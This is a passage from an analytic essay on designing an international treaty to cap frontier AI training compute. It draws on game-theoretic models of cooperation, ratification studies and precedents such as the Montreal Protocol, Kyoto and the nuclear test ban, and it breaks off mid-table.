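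The calculation also assumes that the victim of cheating can resume racing on equal terms. If a secret project could produce a decisive advantage within L periods, ending the agreement in response would come too late. The cheating would have to be detected before the project produced that advantage, however much both sides valued the future.

### Why a longer future can delay a deal

In the table, states that care more about the future can tolerate slower detection. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) accepts this but points out that states must first agree on terms. If they expect a deal to last, better terms are worth more, so each side has more reason to hold out for them.

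In his model, two states must choose between two possible deals, and each waits for the other to give in. Let x be the value to the first state of the deal it prefers, and y the value of the other deal. The costs to the two states of going without an agreement are c₁ and c₂, and r is the rate at which they discount the future. If they do not settle at once, the expected wait is:

(x − y) / (r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

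If x = 1, y = 0, both costs are 5 and the states discount the future at 10% a year, they take one year on average to reach agreement, with a 63% chance of doing so within the first year. If they care more about the future and discount it at 5% a year, the average wait is two years and the chance of agreement in the first year falls to 39%.

These waits come from the model's least efficient outcome, so states may settle sooner. Real negotiators can also choose among many compromises, and Fearon concedes that it is theoretically unclear whether his result then holds. He supports it with examples, such as long border disputes, but does not test it systematically.

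Fearon's best evidence concerns the early Cold War. Downs and colleagues would explain the lack of deep arms control by the fear of cheating, and he agrees that this was part of the reason. The Soviet Union refused inspections on its territory, and the superpowers' first important limits covered activities that each could check from outside, such as nuclear tests in the atmosphere. But if fear of cheating had been the main obstacle, American leaders should have regretted it and looked hard for ways around it. Instead, many officials under President Eisenhower preferred to keep arming. In 1955 his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not keep up indefinitely, and that the United States should not give away its bargaining power for little in return.

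American officials who believe their country leads in AI could reason the same way. Better inspection technology would do little to change their minds, because they would still expect better terms later. China might refuse a cap that froze its disadvantage in chips. Fearon's model suggests that a cap lasting one or two years would be easier to negotiate than a permanent one, because each side would lose less by accepting the other's terms. But a short agreement also leaves each side with less to lose by cheating.

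### A deep proposal for AI

The Council of Europe's AI convention is shallow, since it allows a company to train a model of any size. At the other extreme is the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Its rules depend on the size of the training run:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Only with advance approval and monitoring |
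| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |

For runs in the monitored range, a developer would have to give an international technical body access to its code and data and use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, could complete a 10^22 FLOP run in about a week and a 10^24 FLOP run in about two years. The draft would require owners to move any larger group of chips to declared sites, where inspectors could check how they are used.

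The ban on research is more unusual. It covers better methods for training general-purpose models, ways of spreading training across many sites, and improvements in the design and manufacture of AI chips. Members could not fund, publish or teach prohibited research. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue, and the technical body could permit larger training runs for purposes it considered safe, such as self-driving cars.

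Scher and colleagues defend the research ban with an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three every year. At that rate, after three years a training run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what had previously taken 27 times as much compute. Inspectors would have to track smaller and smaller groups of chips, and eventually home computers. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer design behind today's language models cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

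The draft sets such a low cap because nobody can predict, before training a model, what it will be able to do. By the drafters' count, between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. People could keep using those models, so the draft would stop further progress without removing existing AI.

An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would run the agreement. It would decide by consensus, and each member could veto the decisions of the technical body. The body's director could change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Other states could join the agreement and attend some discussions, but would have no vote unless the council admitted them. Scher and colleagues argue that this arrangement reflects who holds power over AI, and that having fewer vetoes would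 make it easier to update the rules as the technology changes.

The draft contains the strong enforcement that Downs and colleagues would expect a deep treaty to need. Its penalties range from sanctions to sabotage and military strikes on data centres, but they would be most useful against smaller states. The council needs consensus to order a surprise inspection or declare a violation, so the United States and China could each block a finding against itself. Either could still act alone under the draft's self-defence provisions, but attacking a nuclear power's data centres would be extremely dangerous. The main deterrent to a violation by either of these two countries, which matter most, would be the prospect of the race resuming, as in the calculation above.

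Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement would have serious drawbacks. The world would give up useful AI abilities, possibly for decades, and the United States would give up its lead. Inspections could leak secrets, industry and financial markets would suffer, and governments could abuse the new powers to monitor chips and researchers. They think an unrestrained race would concentrate power even more. They also concede that there was no political will for such an agreement when they wrote.

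### What each state would have to stop doing

We can estimate the draft's depth by comparing its terms with what each state's companies and researchers do now or seem likely to do.

| State or group | What it would have to stop |
|---|---|
| United States | Training new frontier models; research on better general-purpose AI; designing faster AI chips; running large groups of chips without foreign inspection |
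| China | The same training and research; improving its own AI chips to catch up with American ones |
| Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands | Research on better ways to make AI chips; selling AI chips or the machines that make them to non-members |
| European Union and Britain | Training large general-purpose models; much of the research at companies and universities, including Google DeepMind's in London |
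| India | Any plan to train a large general-purpose model of its own |
| States with no frontier developer | Very little now, though they would give up the option for later |

The draft is deepest for the United States and China, but they would give up different things. American companies would lose the future profits of their lead, though people could still use the models those companies have already trained. China would have to stop improving its chips while they were still behind. In return, it could buy foreign chips more easily, since the draft presumes approval for sales between members. But it would depend on suppliers whose governments might cut it off. In Fearon's model, a lopsided deal is harder to enforce because the side with the worse terms has more reason to break it.

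The chip-making states would also give up a great deal, even though most of them train few frontier models. By itself, a cap on training compute would cost them some sales, but the research ban would stop their most valuable industries from improving one of their main products. Dropping that ban would make the treaty easier for them to accept but the cap less effective.

Scher and colleagues also sketch a gradual route to the full agreement. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration and limited exchanges of information, then notify each other of large training runs, and only later negotiate the cap and test ways to check it. An agreement can gain stronger enforcement as it grows deeper, as happened in trade, but moving from the original GATT in 1947 to the agreement that created the WTO in 1994 took 47 years.

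## Many members or strict terms: the trade-off and its exceptions

There is a supposed trade-off in international cooperation: all else being equal, the stricter a treaty's terms, the fewer states are willing to join. *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?* (Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, 2013) illustrates this with a case from Downs and colleagues. Mediterranean governments agreed on a plan to protect their shared sea, but they reached consensus only by dropping any meaningful limit on dumping and leaving out enforcement, and pollution then increased.

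Some researchers use the same name for a different claim, that admitting a reluctant state forces the other members to do less. This claim is about what negotiators write into a treaty, whereas the first is about who ratifies the finished text, so either could be true without the other.

### Why a coalition may stay small

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, starts from the fact that no outside authority can enforce a treaty between states, so an agreement lasts only if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. He concludes that such agreements can do little when many countries share the problem.

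In the simplest version of the theory, all states are identical. Restraint costs a state c and gives every state, including itself, a benefit b. No state gains by restraining itself alone, because b is less than c, but all would gain if all did it. Treaty members do whatever is best for them as a group. In a treaty with k members, one member's restraint costs the group c and brings the group kb, so members restrain themselves only if:

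kb ≥ c

The size of the stable coalition is the smallest whole number k that meets this condition. Suppose b = 2 and c = 5, so c/b = 2.5.

| Members | Payoff to each member | Payoff to each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 (restraint does not pay) | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 |

Three states join. If one of them left, the other two would give up, and the leaver's payoff would fall from 1 to 0. A fourth state's payoff would fall from 6 to 3 if it joined, so it stays out.

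The coalition has three members however many states there are, so the share of the gains from full cooperation that it achieves falls from 30% with ten states to less than 2% with 190. Raising the stakes doesn't help either. If b rises to 4, cooperation becomes more valuable, but the coalition shrinks because two members are enough to make restraint worthwhile.

This version has no trade-off between membership and depth. If the treaty required half as much from each member, the cost and the benefit would both halve, and three states would still join. This version therefore explains why membership might be small whatever the terms.

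The result depends heavily on three assumptions. The first is that when one member leaves a larger coalition, the rest carry on. If ten members promised to abandon the treaty as soon as one left, and were believed, all ten would stay. But the promise isn't credible, because the remaining nine would still gain by continuing. The second assumption is that outsiders enjoy the full benefit, which trade restrictions can change. The third is that members fully maximise their joint gains. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* relaxes the third assumption. In its model, a small coalition can grow large over time, and broad, shallow, short-lived agreements leave everyone better off than narrow, deep, long-lived ones.

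It is also unclear how general the theory is. In *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*, Karp and Simon (2012) point out that the consensus on small coalitions rests on examples with particular formulas for costs and benefits.

The assumption that each state's restraint adds the same benefit whatever the others do is roughly right for pollution but doubtful for AI. If a single sufficiently capable model could cause a global disaster, restraint by two states is worth little once a third trains such a model. Suppose three states could train it, each loses 5 by stopping, and each gains 10 only if all three stop. When the other two have stopped, the third gets a net 5 by joining and 0 by staying out, so it joins. All three stopping is therefore stable, but so is none of them stopping. If the third state believes it could control the model and would gain 8 from being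 the only one with it, it stays out and the agreement fails. Barrett's free-rider problem therefore matters less among governments that fear the technology itself than among those that fear only a rival getting it first.

### What ratification records show

The climate treaties allow a fairly direct comparison. The UN climate convention (1992) mainly requires members to report and review what they do, while the Kyoto Protocol (1997) sets numerical emission limits for some countries. Von Stein (2008), in *The International Law and Politics of Climate Change*, analysed ratification of both and found support for the trade-off. Soft commitments attracted many states, but hard ones tended to deter the states whose practices were furthest from what the treaty required. Results were mixed for provisions that gave states more flexibility. One was associated with more ratification, as she expected,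 while another tended to be associated with less.

Bernauer and colleagues counted 170 ratifications of the UN climate convention and 109 of the Kyoto Protocol by 2006. The protocol had been open for a shorter time, so the early pace of ratification is a fairer comparison. The convention got the 50 ratifications it needed and entered into force less than two years after its adoption. More than two years after its own adoption, the protocol had 84 signatories but only 22 parties, according to Barrett's *International Cooperation and the International Commons*.

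Most of the states that ratified Kyoto had no emission limit under it, so even these counts don't show the main difficulty. *The Comparative Politics of Climate Change* compares the United States and Australia, which had not ratified, with Japan, Russia, Canada and the European Union, which had. Among these six, those with more demanding targets faced stronger domestic political opposition to ratification.

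Bernauer and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 211 global environmental treaties. They recorded whether each treaty had certain features, counted its ratifications by 2006, and allowed for how long it had been open. The table gives some of the estimated differences in ratifications.

| Feature of the treaty | Difference in ratifications |
|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | −30% |
| Monitoring | +6%, not significant |
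| Enforcement | +6%, not significant |
| Dispute settlement | +29% |
| Its own secretariat | −34% |
| Deals with a global public good | −45% |

The results support only part of the trade-off. Treaties with numerical targets had fewer ratifications, but those with monitoring and enforcement did not. Assistance for developing countries had an even stronger association with ratification. Bernauer and colleagues conclude that governments don't necessarily have to water down a treaty to attract members.

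The estimates are imprecise, however. Their standard errors imply 95% confidence intervals of roughly −49% to −4% for numerical targets and −22% to +44% for enforcement, so enforcement clauses could still deter ratification substantially. The coding also treats weak and strong enforcement clauses alike. Bernauer and colleagues acknowledge that most enforcement clauses in these treaties may be little more than nominal, in which case governments had no reason to fear them.

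Like other ratification data, the data from Bernauer and colleagues leave out strict clauses that negotiators dropped and treaties they never finished. Bernauer and colleagues think their figures probably understate how much specific obligations, and perhaps monitoring and enforcement, deter states from ratifying.

Spilker and Koubi, two members of the same team, used a different design and found that "hard" treaties do deter ratification. They followed 162 countries and 220 environmental treaties from 1950 to 2000. They count dispute resolution procedures as part of what makes a treaty hard, but in the earlier table, dispute settlement is associated with more ratifications. The disagreement suggests that the answer depends a good deal on how researchers measure depth and whether they follow treaties or countries.

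A compute cap would have a numerical target and would address a global problem. Of the features in the table that are relevant to its purpose, these two are the most clearly associated with low membership. The studies of many treaties are less useful for predicting which members it would lose, because they count a ratification by the United States the same as one by San Marino.

### Different obligations for different members

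Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, argues that adding a reluctant state weakens a treaty only if every member must adopt the same policy. He begins with eleven states, ordered from most to least willing to restrain themselves, where those that join choose a single rule by majority vote. If only the five most willing states join, they get the rule that the third state prefers. If all eleven join, they get the weaker rule that the sixth prefers.

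Gilligan then lets the treaty set a different limit for each state. He gives an example with five states. Without an agreement, four would each emit one unit of pollution and the fifth would emit two. One of the four proposes the terms.

| | All five join | The fifth state stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer's emissions | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Emissions of each of the other three | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Fifth state's emissions | 1.34 | 2.00 |
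| Total emissions | 2.18 | 3.47 |

Excluding the reluctant state raises total pollution by 59%. It also makes the other three pollute more, because they have less reason to cut when the fifth state gives them nothing in return. The willing states never needed to relax their own limits to attract the fifth, because it wanted high emissions for itself and low ones for everyone else.

The fifth state would still do better outside, where it could benefit from the others' cuts without making its own. In the model, it joins only because Gilligan assumes that a treaty fails unless every invited state accepts it. This assumption, which he acknowledges is a limitation, removes the temptation to free ride that is central to Barrett's theory. Giving members different obligations can therefore address the concern that reluctant members weaken the rules, but it doesn't stop states from free riding.

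The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals is one of his examples of a treaty with unequal obligations. Only 29 states and the European Community had joined when it entered into force in 1989, but it already covered most of the relevant activity, because they accounted for 82% of world consumption of the main chemicals.

Gilligan's argument applies only partly to AI. Pollution from five states adds up, so if one state gets a lenient limit, the others' cuts still help. But if the danger from AI depends on the most capable model anywhere, a cap of 10^24 FLOP for most members and 10^26 for one reduces the danger no more than a cap of 10^26 for everyone. The cap would therefore probably have to be the same for all members. They could still accept different obligations on chip sales, inspections and compliance deadlines, which may leave enough room for a bargain.

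### Starting small or starting broad

In a 1998 model, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued that treaties with a few committed founders tend to become deeper than treaties that start with many members. According to Gilligan, their argument relies on the single rule from the eleven-state example. The founders set a strict rule and admit other states only as they become willing to accept it, so each newcomer changes the rule very little. If all eleven join on the first day, the less willing states help write the rule.

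The history of the European Union gives this some support. Six countries founded its predecessor, and some other western European states were unwilling to integrate as far. Later, countries had to meet conditions on inflation and budget deficits before they could adopt the common currency. Gilligan notes that cooperation deepened even as the membership grew. Chacha and Nussipov make a similar distinction for trade in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*. They argue that a larger group makes a first agreement shallower because its members want different things, but they do not expect the same effect in follow-up agreements.

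The opposite approach is to begin with a broad framework and add stricter protocols later. Governments did this for the ozone layer, adopting a framework convention without reduction targets in 1985 and the Montreal Protocol two years later. A framework can bring in states before they accept that they need to do much, and it gives them shared data and a regular place to negotiate. When evidence of harm grows, they can negotiate stricter terms without first having to settle who should take part.

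But joining the framework doesn't commit a state to the protocols that follow. The United States ratified the climate convention but never the Kyoto Protocol. Barrett criticises the Kyoto negotiators for focusing on targets and timetables while neglecting how to secure participation and enforcement. The protocol took effect in 2005, thirteen years after governments adopted the framework, whereas the ozone protocol took effect four years after its framework was adopted.

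A framework works better if members can tighten it without a new treaty each time. *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements lessons from 20 years of INEA* (Kalfagianni and Young, 2022) describes research comparing two ways of doing this: the Montreal Protocol's procedures for speeding up the removal of chemicals and adding new ones, and the Paris Agreement's periodic review of collective progress. Under the Montreal Protocol, a faster schedule for chemicals it already covers binds all members without new ratification. An AI framework would need a similar power to tighten its cap, but states might hesitate to join if the cap could later be tightened without their consent.

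For frontier AI, starting small seems the better choice, mainly because it is faster. Even the successful ozone sequence took four years. A general convention can proceed alongside a smaller agreement, but the United States and China have little reason to wait for it.

### Who could train a frontier model

The case for starting small also depends on how many states matter. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* suggests negotiating climate limits with only the twenty or so largest emitters. For AI the list is much shorter. Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the strongest public models in late 2026. Schwab and colleagues treat California's legal threshold for a frontier model, 10^26 operations, as the dividing line. On published estimates, no developer headquartered outside the United States and China had crossed it by the end of July. France's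 Mistral and Canada's Cohere were both below it.

China has fewer advanced chips than the United States, partly because of American export controls. Yet the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are Chinese, and they trail the strongest American models by only months. Developers can learn from methods and models that others have released, so a follower can reach a known frontier with less compute than the leader used, but it may not be able to go beyond it with so little.

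The number of countries an agreement needs to include also depends on where negotiators set the cap. A thousand Nvidia H100 chips running at full speed would complete a 10^24 FLOP training run in about twelve days. At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, those chips cost about $31 million, which almost any government and many companies could afford. A 10^26 FLOP run in the same time would need 100,000 chips, costing about $3 billion. An agreement between two countries might therefore cover nearly all training above 10^26 FLOP, but if the cap were 10^24 it would leave out many possible violators. A stricter cap needs more members, and for AI this is a worse problem than the one usually claimed, that strict terms drive members away.

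### How quickly an outsider could catch up

Suppose an outsider has a fraction f of the compute it needs to match the best existing model. Let a be the factor by which better methods reduce the compute required each year, and g the factor by which the outsider's chip capacity grows each year. The time it needs is:

T = ln(1/f) / ln(a × g)

We take a as 3, the yearly rate behind the draft treaty's ban on research. If the outsider also doubles its chips every year, g is 2. If suppliers stop selling it chips and it can't make its own, g is 1. Much of the progress in methods comes from American and Chinese developers, so a might fall if they stopped their research and publication. The last column uses 1.5 for that case, which is an assumption, not an estimate.

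| Share of the needed compute | Chips double yearly, a = 3 | No new chips, a = 3 | No new chips, a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 years | 2.1 years | 5.7 years |
| 1% | 2.6 years | 4.2 years | 11.4 years |
| 0.1% | 3.9 years | 6.3 years | 17.0 years |

Controlling the supply of chips gives an outsider's rivals about 60% more time, and slowing research gives them considerably more. These figures assume that the outsider starts from nothing, but it could download an open-weight model and continue training it, which might cut the wait to less than a year. AI systems that help with research could also raise *a* well above 3. An agreement among leading developers would delay the outsider longer if it stopped them from releasing new weights.

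### Three possible memberships

The estimates below apply to a cap near the present frontier. They combine this calculation with evidence on who now trains frontier models. The true times could be shorter for an outsider that starts from downloaded weights.

| Members | Activity covered | Who could catch up outside | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China | Nearly all frontier training | Developers in France, Canada, Britain or another state with money and power supplies | One to three years |
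| Those two plus Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands | Nearly all frontier training and most production of advanced chips | A state or company that already has many chips | Two to four years |
| Nearly every state | Legal training above the cap almost everywhere | A large holdout or a secret project | Depends mostly on detection |

An agreement between two states avoids much of the free riding in Barrett's model. Neither can expect the other to continue alone, so each knows that leaving would end the restraint. But the two may value restraint differently. Suppose restraint by either state is worth 4 to the United States and 2 to China, and the state restraining itself loses 5. If both restrain themselves, the United States has a net gain of 3 and China a net loss of 1. Together they gain 2, so a deal is possible, but only if the United States gives China something in return. China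 could equally be the state that values restraint more.

This agreement would last only until someone else caught up, which Scher and colleagues expected in 2025 would take the next developer a couple of years. American companies might also move researchers and equipment to a third country, and Britain already hosts many of Google DeepMind's staff. The two governments could forbid such moves, but they have less control over people who resign and join a foreign competitor.

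Adding the chip supply chain would bring in only four more governments and lengthen the time before anyone caught up. Because each of the four is hard to replace, each is less likely to stay out and rely on the others, but each can also demand large concessions for joining. The Netherlands might hold out for compensation for lost sales of chip-making machines, and Taiwan for security guarantees that China would refuse. The agreement would also not affect chips that suppliers had already delivered elsewhere.

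Near-universal membership would close more of these gaps. Most states would give up little under a high cap, so they may join more readily than the environmental record suggests. The few that want to keep the option of building a large model, such as India, would be harder to persuade. If the agreement could not take effect until all of them joined, any one of them could delay it.

The best sequence is probably for the United States and China to agree first and bring in the chip-making states within months. Others could join at any time, but negotiators would focus on recruiting those with large data centres. If they choose a cap as low as 10^24, they would need broad membership almost from the start, because too many outsiders could exceed it.

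### The states left out

One objection to an agreement among two or six governments is that it would exclude most of the countries it affects. Schwab and colleagues note that a small number of developers make the most consequential decisions about frontier models, while the risks are global. Many governments outside the frontier are more concerned about getting a fair share of the benefits. A cap written by the leading countries could let them keep the most capable existing models while leaving other countries unable to build equivalents.

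Including more states in negotiations doesn't automatically solve this. Eleven states from outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate its AI convention. Five were Latin American and the rest were high-income countries. None were from Africa, South Asia, Southeast Asia or continental East Asia. Cameroon and Ghana became observers on the responsible committee only in 2025, after governments had settled the text.

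Defenders of a small agreement can reply that it restricts only its members. In Barrett's example, outsiders get 6 while members get 1, because outsiders benefit from the members' restraint without restricting themselves. If frontier AI is as dangerous as supporters of a cap believe, a farmer in Ghana benefits when the United States and China observe the cap, whether or not Ghana had a vote. A long negotiation over representation would also leave that farmer exposed to the risk in the meantime.

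This is a good reply for an agreement that binds only the United States and China. It is much weaker once the chip-making states join and refuse to sell to outsiders, because the outsiders then bear a burden they never accepted. Members could meet part of the objection by letting any state join on published terms and giving new members a say in how the rules change. They could also set a date for reviewing the advantage that the cap gives to whoever was ahead when it began. Without such terms, an excluded government would have more reason to welcome a developer trying to escape the cap.

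## Treaty terms that bring states in and keep them in

Whether a government joins a treaty depends on how much restraint the treaty requires, when it takes effect, what states lose by staying out, what members receive, and how a member can leave.

### Conditions for entry into force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids all nuclear explosions. By September 2026, 188 states had signed it and 179 had ratified it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Thirty years after it opened for signature, it is still not in force because 44 named states must all ratify it first. These states had research or power reactors when governments negotiated the text, according to Reaching Critical Will's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs*.

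Nine of the 44 required ratifications are missing. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel, which signed but never ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea, which never signed. The ninth state is Russia, which ratified in 2000 but revoked its ratification in 2023 to "mirror" the American position, according to the Arms Control Association. Because the treaty isn't in force, neither is its requirement that a withdrawing member give six months' notice. Indonesia was the most recent of the 44 to ratify, in February 2012, according to Global Issues' *UN chief appeals for countries to sign nuclear test-ban treaty* (2021).

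The United States would have accepted a treaty that took effect once the five recognised nuclear powers and a certain number of other, unnamed states had ratified it. China insisted that India, Israel and Pakistan also be required to ratify, and Russia would not join without China. The Strategist's *Powerful nuclear norms trump tinkering with treaties*, which gives this account, calls the resulting entry-into-force clause a strategic error. It was an error for anyone who wanted a binding ban soon, but it suited China because the treaty cannot bind China until it also binds India.

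Long lists of required states are risky even when most of those states are willing. Suppose each named state has a 95% chance of ratifying within some period, independently of the others. The chance that all n of them ratify is 0.95^n:

| Named states | Chance that all ratify |
|---|---|
| 2 | 90% |
| 6 | 74% |
| 44 | 10% |

Governments watch one another when deciding whether to ratify. Observer Research Foundation's *CTBT remains an elusive goal* gives the US Senate's rejection of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999 as the main reason China and others have not ratified it. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, has published a prediction that China would probably ratify if the United States did. Even if that is right, India, Pakistan or North Korea could still keep the treaty out of force.

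Governments have nonetheless almost stopped testing. The Korea Times reports more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945 but fewer than 12 in the past three decades. The treaty may have contributed, but the decline began earlier. The Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk, where 456 explosions took place, closed in 1991, five years before the treaty opened for signature. An unratified AI treaty would probably restrain states less. The main nuclear powers had already stopped testing or were about to stop when the test ban treaty opened, whereas AI developers train new models all the time.

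A treaty can instead enter into force after a set number of ratifications, as the Council of Europe's AI convention does, or once the ratifying states account for a set share of the relevant activity. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals needed eleven ratifications from members that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption. A share requirement ensures that the treaty covers most of the problem when it takes effect, without naming any state whose ratification is essential. But if the required share is T, any state with more than 1 − T of the activity can still block the treaty by not ratifying.

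This happened with the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which could take effect only after states responsible for 55% of industrialised countries' 1990 carbon dioxide emissions had ratified it. The United States, with 36%, refused to ratify. Without Russia's 17%, the others could reach only 47%, which gave Russia an unintended veto. Russia ratified in late 2004, months after the European Union agreed to support its bid to join the World Trade Organization.

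The 1967 treaty that bans nuclear weapons in Latin America required ratification by every state in the region, among other conditions, before it could take effect, but it let each state waive these conditions for itself. The treaty took effect in 1969 among the states that did so, while Cuba did not ratify until 2002. A similar waiver in an AI treaty would suit states that are willing to go first. It would be less useful to the United States or China, since neither is likely to accept a cap on training compute while the other is not bound by one.

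### Penalties for outsiders

The Montreal Protocol's members had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-members a year after it took effect, and later to stop exporting to them. They also restricted imports of products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators. In Barrett's coalition model, non-members benefit from the members' restraint without restraining themselves. Trade restrictions make staying out costly, and the cost rises as more states join because each new member closes another market to non-members.

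South Korea joined in 1992, at least partly to protect its exports of refrigerators and cars with air conditioning. Members could also exempt a non-member from the trade restrictions if it followed the rules. Taiwan could not join but still reduced its use of the chemicals, which is a useful precedent for an AI agreement that has to cover Taiwan's chip factories.

Trade restrictions were only one reason for the protocol's success. DuPont, the largest producer of the main chemicals, expected to sell the substitutes. An American government analysis in 1988 estimated that the cuts would be worth far more to the United States than they cost, even if no other country made any. Substitutes and low costs best explain why the large producers agreed to act. Trade restrictions better explain why smaller users followed, but their effect is hard to isolate because trade restrictions, cheaper substitutes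 and payments to developing countries all arrived between 1989 and 1993. A state that joined in 1992 was responding to all three.

A compute cap would have to rely more on penalties, because one coolant can replace another but nothing can replace a frontier model. Members would also have less reason to impose those penalties. A ban on outsiders' refrigerators helped manufacturers in member states, whereas a ban on chip sales to outsiders would cost members' chip companies money. Governments would have to resist pressure from those companies for as long as the agreement lasted.

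Penalties for outsiders can attract members, but penalties for members that break the rules may deter states from joining. In *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*, Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020) studied signatures of 619 environmental agreements. In their main model, which covers 2004 to 2014, a state's odds of signing a treaty were about 85% lower if the treaty allowed sanctions for violations. Bernauer and colleagues had found no significant effect of enforcement clauses on ratification, but they also counted weak clauses.

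States can use penalties that a treaty's text leaves out. Koremenos (2014) contrasts the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which has no formal provisions for punishment, with international coffee agreements, which describe penalties in great detail. She argues that negotiators may omit such provisions on purpose. Canada, for example, threatened to withhold uranium from Italy, a penalty the NPT does not mention. Chip-making states could likewise restrict sales under their own export laws, without needing every member to agree to a list of sanctions.

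### Payments and access

China and India stayed out of the Montreal Protocol at first, and both expected to use far more of the ozone-depleting chemicals it restricted as more of their people bought refrigerators. In 1990 members agreed to create a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs of switching to substitutes. They set its first three-year budget at $160 million and promised up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

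This timing is good evidence that money mattered, though both countries also faced the trade restrictions. In the research that Kalfagianni and Young reviewed, large developing countries also took more interest in other environmental agreements when these came with financial assistance and technology. In Verdier's model of the NPT, a uniform reward large enough to persuade the most reluctant states gives all the others more than they need to join. The ozone fund avoided this problem by paying the extra costs of particular projects, so a country with little to convert received little.

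The NPT offered access to technology instead. Article IV promises members the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge for peaceful nuclear energy. For years this was a weak reason to join because outsiders could get help too. India, which never joined, made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied. Access became a much stronger reason to join once suppliers began to withhold it, as Italy, Japan and South Korea found in the two years after the Indian test.

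India's reactor also shows that a state can use what it receives for the activity the treaty is meant to prevent. Advanced chips carry the same risk, because a member could accept them, leave the agreement and train a model above the cap. Cloud access, which means using chips in someone else's data centre over the internet, is safer to offer because the provider can cut it off the same day. But a government may not want its hospitals and companies to depend on computers a foreign power can switch off, so members would probably have to offer reluctant states some chips as well, and inspect those chips.

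### Reservations and different obligations

*(Re)discovering the continent* (Koremenos 2016) reports that, in a random sample of agreements, states had attached reservations to 32% of human rights agreements by the time they entered into force, but to only 1% of economic ones. A likely reason is that a reservation to a human rights treaty mostly affects people in the reserving state, while a reservation to a trade agreement would withdraw a concession that the other side had received in exchange for its own.

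States seem more likely to sign flexible agreements. Peacock and colleagues scored each agreement's flexibility from 0 to 3, based on whether states could make reservations, modify the agreement later or opt out of particular provisions. Each additional point roughly doubled the odds that a state would sign. In the same model, treaties with more specific environmental obligations also attracted more signatures, whereas Bernauer and colleagues found that numerical targets were associated with fewer ratifications. The results may differ because signing a demanding treaty commits a government to much less than ratifying it does.

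A compute cap resembles an economic agreement in this respect. If China accepted the cap with a reservation for military models, the United States would gain little by observing it. Negotiators can prohibit reservations and still accommodate poorer states. The Montreal Protocol allows no reservations, but it gave developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main chemicals per person ten extra years to comply. An AI agreement could give states with few chips more time to register them and prepare for inspections, as long as the cap applied from the first day.

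### Withdrawal clauses and notice periods

A withdrawal clause makes a treaty less risky to join because a government can leave if circumstances change, but it also makes the other members' promises less reliable. A notice period is a compromise that lets a state leave but gives the others time to react.

*Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) examines withdrawal clauses in 86 agreements. According to Peacock and colleagues, it found longer notice periods in treaties whose members had more to gain by cheating. *Never Let Me Go* (Huikuri and Shim, 2024) explains Koremenos and Nau's argument that a treaty is more likely to make members wait before leaving if its purpose is to secure a commitment, because an early departure reduces what the remaining members get from it. Both points suggest that a treaty capping AI should require long notice before a member can leave.

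It is less clear that long notice periods encourage states to join. In the main model by Peacock and colleagues, agreements that required more than twelve months' notice had over ten times the odds of gaining a signature as those that required exactly twelve. But only about 2% of the agreements, roughly a dozen, required such long notice, and the effect was negative in data from 1994 to 2004. This makes the result a poor basis for designing a treaty.

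A slow exit process can limit how long a state spends outside an agreement, as happened with the Paris Agreement on climate change. Members had to wait three years before they could give the required year's notice to leave. President Trump announced the American withdrawal in June 2017, but it took effect only in November 2020, the day after he stood for re-election. His successor rejoined, and the United States was outside the agreement for only 107 days, by Huikuri and Shim's count. But a slow exit doesn't protect an agreement permanently. The United States later gave notice again, when the three-year wait no longer applied.

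Huikuri and Shim examined 2,536 investment treaties and found that democracies whose companies invest abroad tend to lock in less democratic partners for longer. Exit terms apply equally to both sides, so a democracy that wants to bind its partner must also bind its own future governments. An American president who distrusted China could hold it to an AI cap for longer only by committing the United States for just as long, and opponents in the Senate could object.

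Governments can also set an end date. More than 80% of the economic agreements in Koremenos's random sample have one, as do just over half of the environmental ones. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005) found that states use fixed terms more when they are less certain about the future. Uncertainty about AI is very high, so a fixed term is the natural choice, but governments would still have to decide what happens when it ends.

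### How a limit on AI could end

The table gives the exit terms of the eight treaties, or pairs of related treaties, in Finke's survey. None of them has criteria for ending the whole treaty.

| Treaty | Duration | Terms for leaving | Use |
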